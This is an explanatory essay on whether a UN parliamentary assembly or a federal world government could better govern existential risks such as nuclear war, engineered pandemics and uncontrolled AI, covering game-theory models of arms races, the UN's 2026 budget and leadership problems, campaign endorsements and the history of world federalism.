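# A UN parliamentary assembly or a federal world government: proposals for governing existential risk

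## Existential risk and the limits of the United Nations

A United Nations (UN) parliamentary assembly and a federal world government are two proposals for political institutions above the nation state. The parliamentary assembly would be a new UN body made up of national parliamentarians or directly elected members. It would sit alongside the General Assembly, where governments hold the seats, and at first it would only give advice. A federal world government would be a much bigger change because it would make laws on a limited list of subjects, apply them to individuals as well as states, and have some means of enforcing them. Supporters have defended both ideas in the name of peace, democracy and human rights. They have also argued that some dangers could end or permanently cripple civilisation, and that no single state can remove these existential risks.

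### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition includes outcomes that people would survive. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) gives the examples of an irreversible social collapse and the permanent enslavement of humanity to a malicious AI. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, but it was not an existential catastrophe by this definition because civilisation recovered.

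Lists of existential threats usually include nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), uncontrolled AI and severe climate change. The main natural additions are asteroids and supervolcanoes. Not every event of these kinds would be an existential threat. Jebari and Adler argue that only a very large nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter severe enough to threaten extinction, and that only a war between great powers is likely to involve such an exchange. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their current weapons, probably would not be large enough. Estimates of the total risk vary widely. One of the best known is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six for this century.

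### Why states take risks that none of them wants

Most of these dangers come from human activity, and governments could reduce nearly all of them through restraint or spending on safety. This is difficult because a state bears the burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone else.

In a simple model, two rival states, A and B, are each developing a dangerous technology. Each can either restrain itself, by testing slowly and accepting limits, or race. If both restrain themselves, each gets an outcome worth 3. A state that races gains 1, because its military or economic edge outweighs its own share of the extra danger. Its rival loses 2, partly because it loses ground to the racing state and partly because it faces danger it did nothing to create.

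| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but any numbers in the same order give the same result, and neither side has to be malicious or miscalculate.

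If an outside authority imposed a penalty of 2 on any state that races, A's payoff from racing would fall from 4 to 2 against a restrained rival, and from 2 to 0 against a racing one. Restraint would then be the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, provided that the authority could detect racing and enforce the penalty.

Some rivalries are easier to resolve than this. If racing alone were worth only 2 to A, perhaps because the technology endangers its owner as much as anyone, A would restrain itself if it thought B was more likely than not to do the same, and race otherwise. Inspection and reliable information might then be enough, with little need for punishment. Much of the disagreement about how strong a world body must be seems to be about whether states merely lack trust in one another or have a reason to cheat even when they expect others to comply.

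When there are many states, the same problem takes the form of free-riding. Suppose a safety measure costs the state that adopts it *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* states, including the adopter. The group gains if *nb* is greater than *c*, but a self-interested state adopts the measure only if *b* is greater than *c*. With ten states, a cost of 10 and a benefit of 2 per state, each measure is worth 20 to the group but returns only 2 to the state that spent 10. If all ten adopted it, each would be 10 better off, yet none has a reason to adopt it alone. (A very large state may be an exception, because its own share of the benefit can cover the cost.) Jebari and Adler see this pattern in climate policy, where some countries spend little on cutting emissions because their own behaviour cannot change the outcome.

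Jebari and Adler also give examples of racing. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. They describe American nuclear weapons development as reckless too, and they blame security competition, the struggle for advantage between powers that feel threatened by each other. The examples show rivalry and carelessness occurring together, but they are weaker evidence that rivalry was the whole cause, since secretive programmes can also be careless for domestic reasons.

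### Sovereignty, anarchy and federation

No existing authority could impose the penalty in the example on a powerful state. States are sovereign, meaning that each has supreme legal authority over its own territory and is subject to no higher authority without its consent. Scholars of international relations call a world of sovereign states an anarchy because no authority above them can settle disputes and enforce law. Trade, diplomacy and most treaties still function under anarchy, in part because states deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate later against those that cheat. This remedy is weakest for existential risks, because a catastrophe may leave no one able to retaliate.

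Under a federation's constitution, the members give certain powers to a common government and keep the rest. Germany, India and the United States are federations. Within its powers, the common government can make laws that apply directly to individuals and can prosecute a person who breaks them, whereas a treaty organisation normally has to ask that person's government to act.

### What the UN can and cannot do

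Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty of 1945, bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". It prohibits members from threatening or using force against other states. It also gives the UN no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures by the Security Council. By default, then, a pathogen laboratory or an AI data centre is a domestic matter for the country where it is located.

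All 193 members sit in the General Assembly with one vote each, so India's vote counts as much as Tuvalu's. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, including disarmament, and needs a two-thirds majority on important questions. But most of its resolutions are recommendations, so a government can ignore one on nuclear weapons without breaking the law. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them. Since 1950 the Assembly has been able to call emergency sessions when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. It has held eleven, but these also end in recommendations. The Assembly's main binding power, under Article 17, is to approve the UN's budget and divide the cost among the members.

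The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the permanent five, always have seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, every UN member agrees to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. The Council itself decides what counts as a threat to the peace, and can then order economic sanctions, have members cut a country's transport and communications links, or take military action. The Charter's wording would allow the Council to treat an engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system as a threat to the peace and issue orders to every state.

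The veto is the main reason to doubt that the Security Council would act against an existential risk if a great power were responsible for it. Any decision that is not procedural requires nine votes in favour, and a vote against by any of the five permanent members defeats it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council considers how to settle that dispute peacefully, but not when it considers enforcement, so a permanent member can block enforcement against itself. The permanent five also have the world's largest nuclear arsenals, and removing the veto would require a Charter amendment that all five accept.

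The Council has no army either. Article 43 commits UN members to make armed forces available to it under special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one, so the Council depends on whichever governments are willing to send troops. Its role is even weaker on disarmament, where Article 26 makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, which it must submit to the members.

### The UN in late 2026

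The veto and the reliance on willing members are both causing problems now. The term of the Secretary-General, António Guterres, ends on 31 December 2026. The General Assembly can appoint a successor only on the Security Council's recommendation. By 4 December the Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on anyone, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth with eleven favourable votes out of fifteen, two more than the Charter requires. Two of the four unfavourable votes came from permanent members, either of which could veto the appointment.

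The organisation is also short of cash. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. World military spending in 2023 was about 700 times as large, by the figure Jebari and Adler cite. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January, but Navarro (2026) points out in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* that cutting costs does little about members that fail to pay. In autumn 2025 the UN Secretariat borrowed $250 million from a reserve fund to cover a month's payroll, then took another $357 million from a special account and from closed tribunals. It still came close to running out of money in December.

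The United States, whose share of the regular budget is 22 per cent, accounts for most of the shortfall. It paid nothing in 2025, according to The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026), and the Trump administration has demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for its support. Navarro accepts that American complaints about duplication and bureaucratic sprawl have merit, but regards the dues as a binding obligation. The United States paid $827 million in September 2026 and still owes roughly $4.2 billion, including for peacekeeping. In October an Indian delegate put the unpaid contributions to the regular budget at $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and said that one member state owed over 90 per cent of the arrears, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

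One cause of the crisis was the UN's own financial rule that it must return unspent funds to member states, even when they had never paid the money in. The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The Assembly has much less control over the arrears. Under Article 19, a member that owes as much as two full years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* cites experts who warned in August that the United States would have to pay more to avoid losing its vote in January 2027. If it did lose that vote, it would still keep its seat and veto on the Security Council.

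The UN's problems are political as well as financial. *At the U.N. General Assembly, Competition May Outdo Cooperation* (Gowan, Forti and Sekijima, 2026) lists the UN's political irrelevance to some of the world's major crises alongside its recurrent funding shortfalls.

### From an advisory assembly to a world state

Proposals for stronger global institutions differ mainly in how much authority they would transfer from states to a global body. An advisory parliamentary assembly is near the bottom of the scale because it would leave every state's legal position unchanged. A world legislature with limited powers, the central institution of most plans for a federal world government, is higher. It might pass binding law on nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens but leave schools, policing and most taxation alone. Federalists justify that division by subsidiarity, the principle that a decision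 belongs to the lowest level of government able to handle it. A centralised world state with authority over everything is at the top. The term "world state" on its own covers any single authority with a legitimate monopoly of organised force over the whole world, including a federal government with such a monopoly.

A single scale is convenient but hides three separate questions that people often treat as one: whom a body represents, what it can decide, and who can enforce its decisions.

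| Body | Whom it represents | What it can decide | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly (existing) | 193 governments, with one vote each | The UN budget; otherwise mostly recommendations | Almost nobody |
| Security Council (existing) | 15 governments, five of them with a veto | Binding measures against threats to the peace | Willing member states |
| UN parliamentary assembly | National parliaments, or voters directly | Nothing binding at first | Nobody |
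| Federal world government | Voters, member states or both | Binding law on listed subjects | World courts and inspectors, with more or less armed force depending on the plan |
| Centralised world state | Depends on its constitution | Any subject | One world authority with a monopoly of force |

The UN's main bodies differ in whom they represent, what they can bind members to do, and whether they can enforce it. The Security Council represents fifteen governments but can bind all 193 member states. The General Assembly represents all of them and can bind them on the budget, but it cannot make its largest contributor pay. Directly elected members might well make the UN more democratic, but a purely advisory assembly could not impose the penalty that changes a government's choice between racing and restraint, so it would have to influence governments in some other way. A body with real enforcement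 power need not be democratic either, which is why critics of world government worry about tyranny even when its advocates promise elections.

Enforcement need not require a single world army, either. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work Jebari and Adler summarise, proposes a federal arrangement instead of a world state that would concentrate the means of violence. The arrangement would tightly restrain states, and nobody could use the most destructive weapons without the agreement of several separate authorities. No central government would hold those weapons.

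## The case for a UN parliamentary assembly

About forty international organisations have a parliamentary assembly, where elected politicians meet alongside the ministers and diplomats who run the organisation. The Council of Europe, NATO and the African Union each have one. According to the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, members usually include delegates from every major political group in a country's parliament, whereas an ordinary delegation represents only the government. The UN has no such body. The campaign, an international network of parliamentarians, civil society groups and scholars that began work in 2007, wants the General Assembly to create one.

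Democracy Without Borders, a civil society organisation, coordinates the campaign. Its executive director, Andreas Bummel, wrote *A World Parliament* (2018) with Jo Leinen, a German politician and former member of the European Parliament. Bummel has also worked on the proposal with Maja Brauer, a co-founder of the organisation's German branch. Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, American scholars of international law, made an earlier case in their essay *Toward Global Parliament* (2001). The founders of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had already considered a people's assembly, and in October 1947 Albert Einstein wrote to the General Assembly that directly elected delegates would be freer to follow their consciences.

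Advocates' basic complaint is that the UN does not adequately represent ordinary people. The UN Charter opens with "We the peoples", but the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *The proposal of a UN Parliamentary Assembly* points out that no clause gives ordinary people a way to take part in the UN's decisions. Governments appoint nearly everyone who does take part, so voters who backed the losing side at home have no one to represent them at the UN.

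### From advice to lawmaking

*A World Parliamentary Assembly*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, gives the most detailed design, adapting earlier plans by Dieter Heinrich, a Canadian world federalist, and Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer. National parliaments would choose members from their own ranks, roughly in proportion to each party's strength, so a country with several seats would send opposition politicians as well as government supporters. Under the chapter's opening formula, 107 of the 193 UN members would have only one seat and could not send both.

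The chapter recommends that parliaments choose the assembly's members by secret ballot, to weaken party pressure, and that women hold about 40 per cent of the seats. Members would serve at most two four-year terms and have legal protection against retaliation by their own governments. Participation would be voluntary, and participating countries could send retired judges or other distinguished citizens instead of sitting parliamentarians, or hold direct elections from the start.

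At first the assembly would only advise. It could send recommendations to the General Assembly or the Security Council, and Leinen and Bummel suggest that it should be free to discuss anything the General Assembly may discuss. Strauss expects it to oversee other UN bodies by holding hearings, issuing reports and passing resolutions. How effective this oversight is would depend on the assembly's right to information. Unless UN officials had to answer its questions and hand over documents, it would learn only what they chose to tell it.

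In later stages, voters would elect all members directly, and the assembly would share in some of the General Assembly's decisions. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly mentions two, adopting the UN's budget and electing the Secretary-General. A share in the budget decision would be more valuable, because the General Assembly's decisions on the budget are binding. A share in electing the Secretary-General would change less than it seems to, since the Security Council would still pick the candidate, and such a share would not have ended the deadlock of late 2026.

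In the final stage, the assembly and the General Assembly would become the two chambers of a world parliament, able to pass laws that bind everyone. Under the campaign's conditions, all the members would first have to win democratic elections, and the General Assembly would have to agree to each law. States would also have to amend the Charter or sign a new treaty, because the General Assembly has no general lawmaking power to pass on. None of the advocates gives a date for this stage. The closest any comes is the chapter's suggestion that the assembly keep its first seat formula for four terms, or sixteen years, while it builds a reputation.

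### How the assembly might reduce existential risk

*A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly* (Brauer and Bummel, 2020), written during the coronavirus pandemic, calls the world's response incoherent, slow and insufficient. It blames a "scale mismatch" between a political order of nation states and problems that require global action. Democracy Without Borders' *Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* makes the same point about climate change, where the UN seeks consensus among almost 200 competing states and gets "too little, too late". It argues that elected representatives would do better because living sustainably is in humanity's collective interest even when no single nation gains by going first.

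One of the argument's three parts is scrutiny. The international bodies that deal with disease, nuclear material and disarmament answer to governments, which may prefer not to publicise a failure they share. Parliamentarians from opposition parties have less reason to protect those governments. After a badly handled outbreak, for instance, they could ask the World Health Organization (WHO) what it knew and when, and whether any member state had withheld data. However, the WHO has its own constitution and governing body, so a parliamentary assembly attached to the General Assembly could invite its officials but not compel them to attend. The campaign accepts that there are similar difficulties with the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, where oversight would require separate agreements or changes to each organisation's statutes.

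Members of the assembly could also vote with colleagues from other countries who shared their politics, whereas diplomats vote as their foreign ministries direct. Applying this to war, Falk and Strauss expect coalitions to form around world views and interests instead of nationality, and they think compromises among these coalitions might gradually undermine a system in which heavily armed states make the decisions. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* cites the European Parliament as support, since its members sit in political groups rather than national delegations.

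The European example shows that elected politicians can organise across borders, but it is weaker evidence that they would put humanity first when their own country stood to lose. A member whose voters work in coal mines or AI companies has an electoral incentive to defend those industries, and direct election might strengthen that incentive. Members from a governing party would probably follow their government's line most of the time, as they do at home. The free-rider problem could therefore reappear inside the assembly. Opposition members seem the most likely source of independent votes, but more than half the countries might send no opposition members.

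Finally, Heinrich expects the assembly's members to use their political skills and access to national leaders to lobby persistently for a Charter amendment that would give the assembly real powers. It is plausible that politicians would behave this way, and the European Parliament did gain powers over several decades. But this lobbying would help reduce existential risk only if governments agreed to the amendment.

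An advisory assembly might also change a government's incentives more directly. In the two-state race, each state gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. If opposition members took evidence from a hearing back to their own parliament, and the resulting scandal hurt the government by more than that gain, the government would do better to hold back. This could happen in a country with competitive elections and a free press, but is much less likely where the government controls both. If the pressure worked on only one side, the state that held back would get 1, less than the 2 it gets when both race. A body that relies on publicity could therefore leave open societies worse off against closed ones.

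The outlook is better where states race only because they distrust each other, since reliable information can be enough to stop the race. Public hearings might supply some of that information, but the assembly would have no inspectors, and a government with a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to disclose it at a hearing.

### What it could do in its first year

Many claims made for the assembly concern powers it would not have at first. The table lists what each function would require.

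| Function | Available in the first year? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Debating a threat and sending recommendations | Yes | A General Assembly resolution creating the assembly |
| Holding hearings and publishing reports | Yes, with willing witnesses | Staff and money |
| Obtaining UN documents and answers from UN officials | Only if governments grant the right at the start | A clause in the founding resolution |
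| Overseeing the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund or the World Trade Organization | No | An agreement with each organisation, or new statutes |
| Sharing decisions on the UN budget | No | The consent of governments |
| Passing binding law with the General Assembly | No | Direct election, and a Charter amendment or new treaty |

Suppose that in the assembly's first year, a defector alleged that a state was engineering a pathogen as a weapon. A committee could take the defector's testimony, question outside scientists and publish its findings. The full assembly could urge the Security Council to act. But the assembly could not enter the laboratory, make the accused government reply or punish it for refusing. If that government held a Security Council veto, the Council would probably not act on the recommendation.

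The assembly might also be slow. According to the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly's *How could a Parliamentary Assembly at the United Nations be financed?*, full sessions could be held every one or two years and last a few weeks. Committees could meet more often, so they would do most of the work in an emergency.

The assembly's greatest immediate strength would be that its members already sat in national parliaments. A member who heard a defector's evidence could go home and question a minister, demand an inquiry or vote against a budget, and in many countries the government would have to respond. Direct election could weaken this influence. Members would gain their own mandate and more time for global work, but many would no longer sit in a national parliament and so could not question their own ministers. Advocates treat direct election as progress, and it may be for democratic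 legitimacy, but an advisory assembly might have more influence if its members were national parliamentarians.

### Who has endorsed it

In 1993 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons recommended that Canada support the development of a UN parliamentary assembly. In February 2005, 108 Swiss parliamentarians endorsed the idea in an open letter to the UN Secretary-General. That May the Liberal International, a federation of liberal parties, called on UN members to begin deliberations, and in June the European Parliament passed a resolution asking for an assembly with "genuine rights of information, participation and control".

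The Pan-African Parliament, the parliamentary body of the African Union, unanimously backed a UN parliamentary assembly in October 2007 and returned to the idea in May 2016. The East African Legislative Assembly backed it in 2013. In July 2017 the European Parliament asked EU governments to foster a debate on the subject (Bummel 2017, *Lawmakers in Europe Want the UN to Debate a Parliamentary Assembly*), and in July 2018 it asked them to call for the assembly's establishment. The World Federation of United Nations Associations first expressed support in 2006 and did so again in October 2018.

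By December 2025, over 1,800 current and former parliamentarians from 138 countries had backed the campaign, up from 1,540 in 2018. The Inter-Parliamentary Union counts about 44,000 parliamentarians worldwide, so the share of sitting members who have backed it is below roughly 4 per cent.

Recent support has been weaker. On 20 May 2026 the European Parliament voted 369 to 160, with 112 abstentions, to adopt its *Recommendation on the 81st session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2026). The part on UN reform does not repeat the call for a parliamentary assembly. It asks instead for strict limits on the veto, a permanent Security Council seat for the EU, and voting rules that would let a large majority of the General Assembly overcome a veto. The omission does not withdraw the earlier endorsement, but it suggests that the assembly is no longer a high priority for one of its most important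 supporters.

We The Peoples, the wider campaign that now includes the proposal, reports two smaller developments on its page *A UN Parliamentary Assembly*. A working group of the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, referred to the assembly in a report on the UN system. A 2026 civil society declaration on the UN's goals for peace and justice called on governments to consider creating a UN parliamentary body.

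Most of these endorsements come from parliamentarians and civil society groups, who would gain seats or influence. Governments cast the votes in the General Assembly, and their diplomats have less to gain. World federalists in Canada have observed that foreign ministry officials tend to see the UN as a place for sovereign states to bargain and are less likely to see the need for a parliamentary assembly.

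### The dispute with the Inter-Parliamentary Union

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments founded in 1889, believes that it already provides the UN with a parliamentary dimension. In November 2009 one of its committees opposed a UN parliamentary assembly as "incompatible with the strategy for parliamentary interaction with the United Nations", according to minutes quoted in the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *IPU Committee rejects idea of a UN Parliamentary Assembly* (2010). Four years earlier its then Secretary-General, Anders Johnsson, had written that a separate assembly beside the General Assembly made little practical or political sense. The IPU had not always held this view, and from 1904 its members discussed an American proposal for a world parliament with full powers.

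The IPU's claim has some substance. The IPU has 183 member parliaments and has been an observer at the UN since 2002. It distributes its resolutions as General Assembly documents, which it says has brought "a parliamentary dimension" to UN discussions. The Secretary-General's report on the relationship (United Nations, 2025) describes cooperation with parliaments as a core part of the UN's work. The IPU also addresses some of the threats that concern the assembly's advocates. In April 2026 its committee on democracy and human rights adopted a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2026), which says that AI poses risks requiring "urgent, informed and sustained parliamentary engagement".

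The closest existing equivalent to a session of the proposed assembly is the parliamentary hearing that the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) organises at UN headquarters with the President of the General Assembly. About 141 parliamentarians from 46 countries attended the two-day hearing in February 2026, according to the IPU (2026). They heard from experts on UN finance, public trust and the erosion of democracy, and helped draw up recommendations that included defending the UN to constituents, pressing governments to include parliamentarians in their delegations and advocating fair rules for AI. Most of the recommendations were for parliamentarians to carry out at home, and few required a response from the UN.

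Participants surveyed at the hearing did not think that parliaments were well equipped to understand and carry out UN treaties and resolutions, or well informed about their own governments' positions in UN negotiations. This supports the IPU's view that national parliaments need help with their existing duties before anyone adds a new chamber, but it also shows how much remains undone after decades of that help. The survey covered only people who chose to attend a UN event, so it is weak evidence about parliamentarians in general.

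Bummel, in *The case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly and the Inter-Parliamentary Union*, argues that the assembly and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) would complement each other because they have different jobs. The IPU belongs to national parliaments, stands outside the UN and helps parliaments carry out global agreements. The assembly would be a formal UN body whose members sat as individuals and oversaw the UN directly. Cabrera (2015), in *Strengthening Security, Justice, and Democracy Globally*, similarly doubts that the IPU can fully represent the public and oversee institutions at the global level.

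The IPU could in principle take on the oversight role, and some supporters of the assembly would welcome that. Claudia Kissling, an expert at the organisation that became Democracy Without Borders, said in 2010 that the IPU could be a starting point but that there was no sign of this happening soon. The campaign has also said the IPU is not interested in the role.

The IPU is largely right that its debates and recommendations overlap with what the new assembly would do at first. The advocates have a better case on oversight, because the IPU's hearings give parliamentarians no right to demand an answer from the UN. If governments refused to include that right in the founding resolution, the assembly might in its early years be much like the IPU's hearing, but longer and more expensive.

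A UN parliamentary network would be cheaper than an assembly, and both Cabrera and Bummel regard it as a useful first step. A commission led by Madeleine Albright, the former US Secretary of State, and Ibrahim Gambari, a former Nigerian foreign minister, proposed the network in 2015. It would connect national legislators with the UN, as existing networks do for the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Governments could use it to test whether parliamentarians would turn up and UN officials would answer them before paying for a permanent assembly.

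### Whether an advisory body would be worth its cost

Critics also ask why anyone should pay for an assembly that cannot decide anything. According to a 1995 United Nations University report, it was hard to see how the assembly would cover the salaries and travel of possibly over 1,000 representatives, and it could create more duplication and waste. In a 1993 survey of parliamentarians, most respondents thought the public would support the idea but were less sure that people would be willing to pay for it.

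Advocates are vague about what the assembly would cost. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* says the cost is not expected to be "onerous" at first. The campaign gives no figure but says the total would depend on the number of delegates, their pay and staff, the length of sessions and the amount of translation. The Vancouver Sun reported an older estimate of $140 million to $280 million a year. That would be about $250,000 to $490,000 for each of the 567 members in the chapter's first seat formula. An assembly of national parliamentarians, who already have salaries and offices, might cost less.

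These sums are tiny compared with world military spending. If the assembly made a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic even slightly less likely, it would be very good value. But nobody has shown that it would, and the money would probably come from the UN's much smaller budget. The older estimate equals 4 to 8 per cent of the UN's regular budget for 2026, which is already much reduced. Taking the money from existing programmes could weaken the agencies the assembly was meant to improve.

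The campaign says instead that governments would have to enlarge the UN's regular budget to fund the assembly. At its current share of that budget, the United States would owe between $31 million and $62 million a year for the assembly, on top of its arrears. An American government that wants a leaner UN is unlikely to welcome the charge.

Voluntary contributions would avoid that fight, and the campaign suggests a trust fund as a possible way to collect them. Heinrich, however, wanted the assembly to pay its members' salaries and travel from the UN budget, so that they would be independent of their governments and poorer countries could take part on equal terms. If a few rich states provided most of the trust fund's money, they could threaten to withdraw it whenever the assembly investigated them.

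## The case for a federal world government

World federalists agree with campaigners for a parliamentary assembly that the UN gives governments too much say and people too little. But states could still ignore the decisions of a more representative UN. Federalists therefore want a world government whose laws bind individuals, with authority over the few matters that threaten everyone. They first made this case about nuclear war, but it applies to any technology that could endanger the rest of the world if one state misused it or lost control of it.

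### The argument

In outline, the argument is:

1. Sovereign states can break treaties or withdraw from them.
2. Peace within a country depends on laws that bind individuals and on a government that controls the main armed forces.
3. Some weapons could destroy civilisation, so even one failure to control them may be too many.
4. The world therefore needs the same arrangement for those weapons that countries use to keep the peace at home.

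Many historical examples support the claim about treaties. Germany left the League of Nations in 1933 and rearmed. In 2001 the United States announced that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in 2003 North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The disarmament treaties that Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated at the end of the Cold War are now defunct, as Baratta notes in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*.

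Federalists can accept that most states keep most of their treaties, but they are concerned that only an extremely low failure rate is tolerable. If the chance of a catastrophic failure were only 1 per cent a year, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a century. The same arithmetic applies to a world government, so the argument works only if such a government would fail less often than treaties do.

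Federalists want law to bind individuals because a treaty organisation can normally punish only states. Economic sanctions hurt many people who had no part in the offence, and military action against a state is war. If a government were secretly engineering a pathogen, a parliamentary assembly could publish a defector's evidence, while federal inspectors could obtain a warrant, search the laboratory and arrest its director without that government's permission.

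But if soldiers were guarding the laboratory, the inspectors couldn't enforce the warrant unless they had stronger forces behind them. Most federalists therefore also want common control of armed force.

American world federalists have a precedent in their own country's history. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax individuals, and the states often failed to pay, as some UN members do now. The Constitution of 1787 let the federal government tax and prosecute people directly. Yet the new federation had a civil war less than 75 years later, so shared laws and a shared army do not guarantee peace.

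Some experimental evidence also suggests that binding decisions work better than voluntary restraint. Bummel's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) cites a study by Oliver Hauser and colleagues in which successive groups shared a resource. The group almost always exhausted the resource when each person decided how much to take, but the resource survived when a majority vote decided. Hauser's team found that voting worked only if it bound everyone, which an advisory assembly's votes would not do. But the rules of the experiment enforced the vote automatically, so the result does not show how to make an armed state accept a vote it has lost.

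Ranney (2012), in *World Peace Through Law*, thinks federalists offer too narrow a choice when they present only war or world government. Under Ranney's plan, states would have to take their disputes through negotiation, mediation, arbitration and finally a court. An international peace force would back the system, but there would be no world legislature. States could set this up by a separate treaty, as they did for the law of the sea, to avoid the Security Council's veto.

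Ranney admits that the hard question is who would decide when to use the force, but gives only a vague answer. Federalists can fairly reply that somebody must give the order, and somebody must write new rules when a new danger appears. A court can apply existing law to a dispute, but it is poorly suited to writing safety rules for a technology that the treaty's drafters never considered.

### The nuclear one-worlders

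The idea of a world authority with its own armed force is older than the atomic bomb. In 1932 Einstein welcomed a French plan for an international police force and said that nations would first have to renounce unlimited sovereignty. He wanted both the officers and the ranks to be international, because national units would still depend on their own governments. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, trace the idea back to French proposals for the League of Nations, which Britain and the United States opposed.

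The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the idea seem urgent. Scholars call the people who took it up in the following years the nuclear one-worlders. Within weeks of the bombings, Einstein told a reporter that new world wars were inevitable "as long as sovereign states continue to have separate armaments and armaments secrets". In May 1946 he described a world government as the only hope for survival. It would settle conflicts by judicial verdict, under a constitution that all governments had approved, and it alone would have offensive weapons. (The Baruch Plan, which the American government proposed the following month, was narrower and dealt only with atomic energy.)

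Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, did more than anyone to turn the idea into detailed plans. He had advised Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, who told him in 1944 to go home and work out how to stop all future wars. The chapter *UN Executive Council* opens with Clark's objection, made that year, that the proposed veto would let any one great power "paralyze the whole world organization".

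In October 1945 Clark and three others, including the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, called a conference in Dublin, New Hampshire. The Dublin Declaration described the UN as inadequate about a week before its charter came into force. It proposed a world federal government with limited powers sufficient to prevent war, including control of atomic bombs and other major weapons. A legislative assembly would make the laws, and inspectors and a police force would enforce them.

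The movement soon spread beyond the United States. The World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947), from its first international congress, said that humanity could not survive another world conflict. It called for a world government that would enforce law directly on individuals, raise its own revenue, and control atomic energy and other scientific discoveries capable of mass destruction. Those other discoveries would include engineered pathogens and perhaps some AI systems.

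In 1949, 111 members of the US House of Representatives co-sponsored a resolution in favour of developing the UN into a world federation. The world federalist movement nearly died out in the McCarthy era of the early 1950s, according to Ranney, drawing on Baratta's history.

### Three designs

Federalists disagree mostly about how much a world government should do. The Committee to Frame a World Constitution, a group of scholars led by Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, wanted it to do a great deal. In *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues (1948) blamed war on "the competitive anarchy of the national states" and held that peace depends on justice. Their proposed Federal Republic of the World could therefore levy taxes, issue money, approve or reject migration laws and buy out transnational monopolies, as well as keep the peace.

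Under the Chicago draft, voters would elect one delegate per million people to a Federal Convention, which would have more than 8,000 members at today's population. The Convention would meet for thirty days every three years to elect a Council of 99, which would make the laws. It would also elect a President, normally once every six years.

The President would chair both the highest court and the Chamber of Guardians, which would control the armed forces. This is a remarkable concentration of offices, although the other six voting Guardians would come from the Council, and no more than two of the seven could be from the same region. A Tribune of the People would defend individuals and minorities against the government. The post would go to the runner-up in the Convention's vote, so the majority could not simply choose its favourite.

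Clark wrote *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) with Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor. Baratta calls their plan minimalist because it aimed to abolish war rather than solve all of humanity's problems. They kept the UN but rewrote its Charter, printing their text beside the original 111 articles and adding seven annexes (Bingham 1959).

Under the plan, all states would disband their military forces over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only army. An Executive Council without vetoes would replace the Security Council, and world courts could try individuals, including heads of government. A World Equity Tribunal of fifteen members, elected for life, would recommend solutions to political disputes that legal rules could not settle. A solution would be binding if four-fifths of the General Assembly accepted it.

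Lopez-Claros and colleagues have updated the plan for the Peace Force, which would now have between 600,000 and 1.2 million full-time volunteers, no more than 5 per cent of them from any one country, and no weapons of mass destruction. They estimate that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 for each person in the world, compared with $234 under the present system. Those savings depend on national disarmament, because the Peace Force would be an extra expense if states kept their armies.

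The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2026) continues the practice of redrafting the Charter. *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter* lists Clark and Einstein among the drafters' influences.

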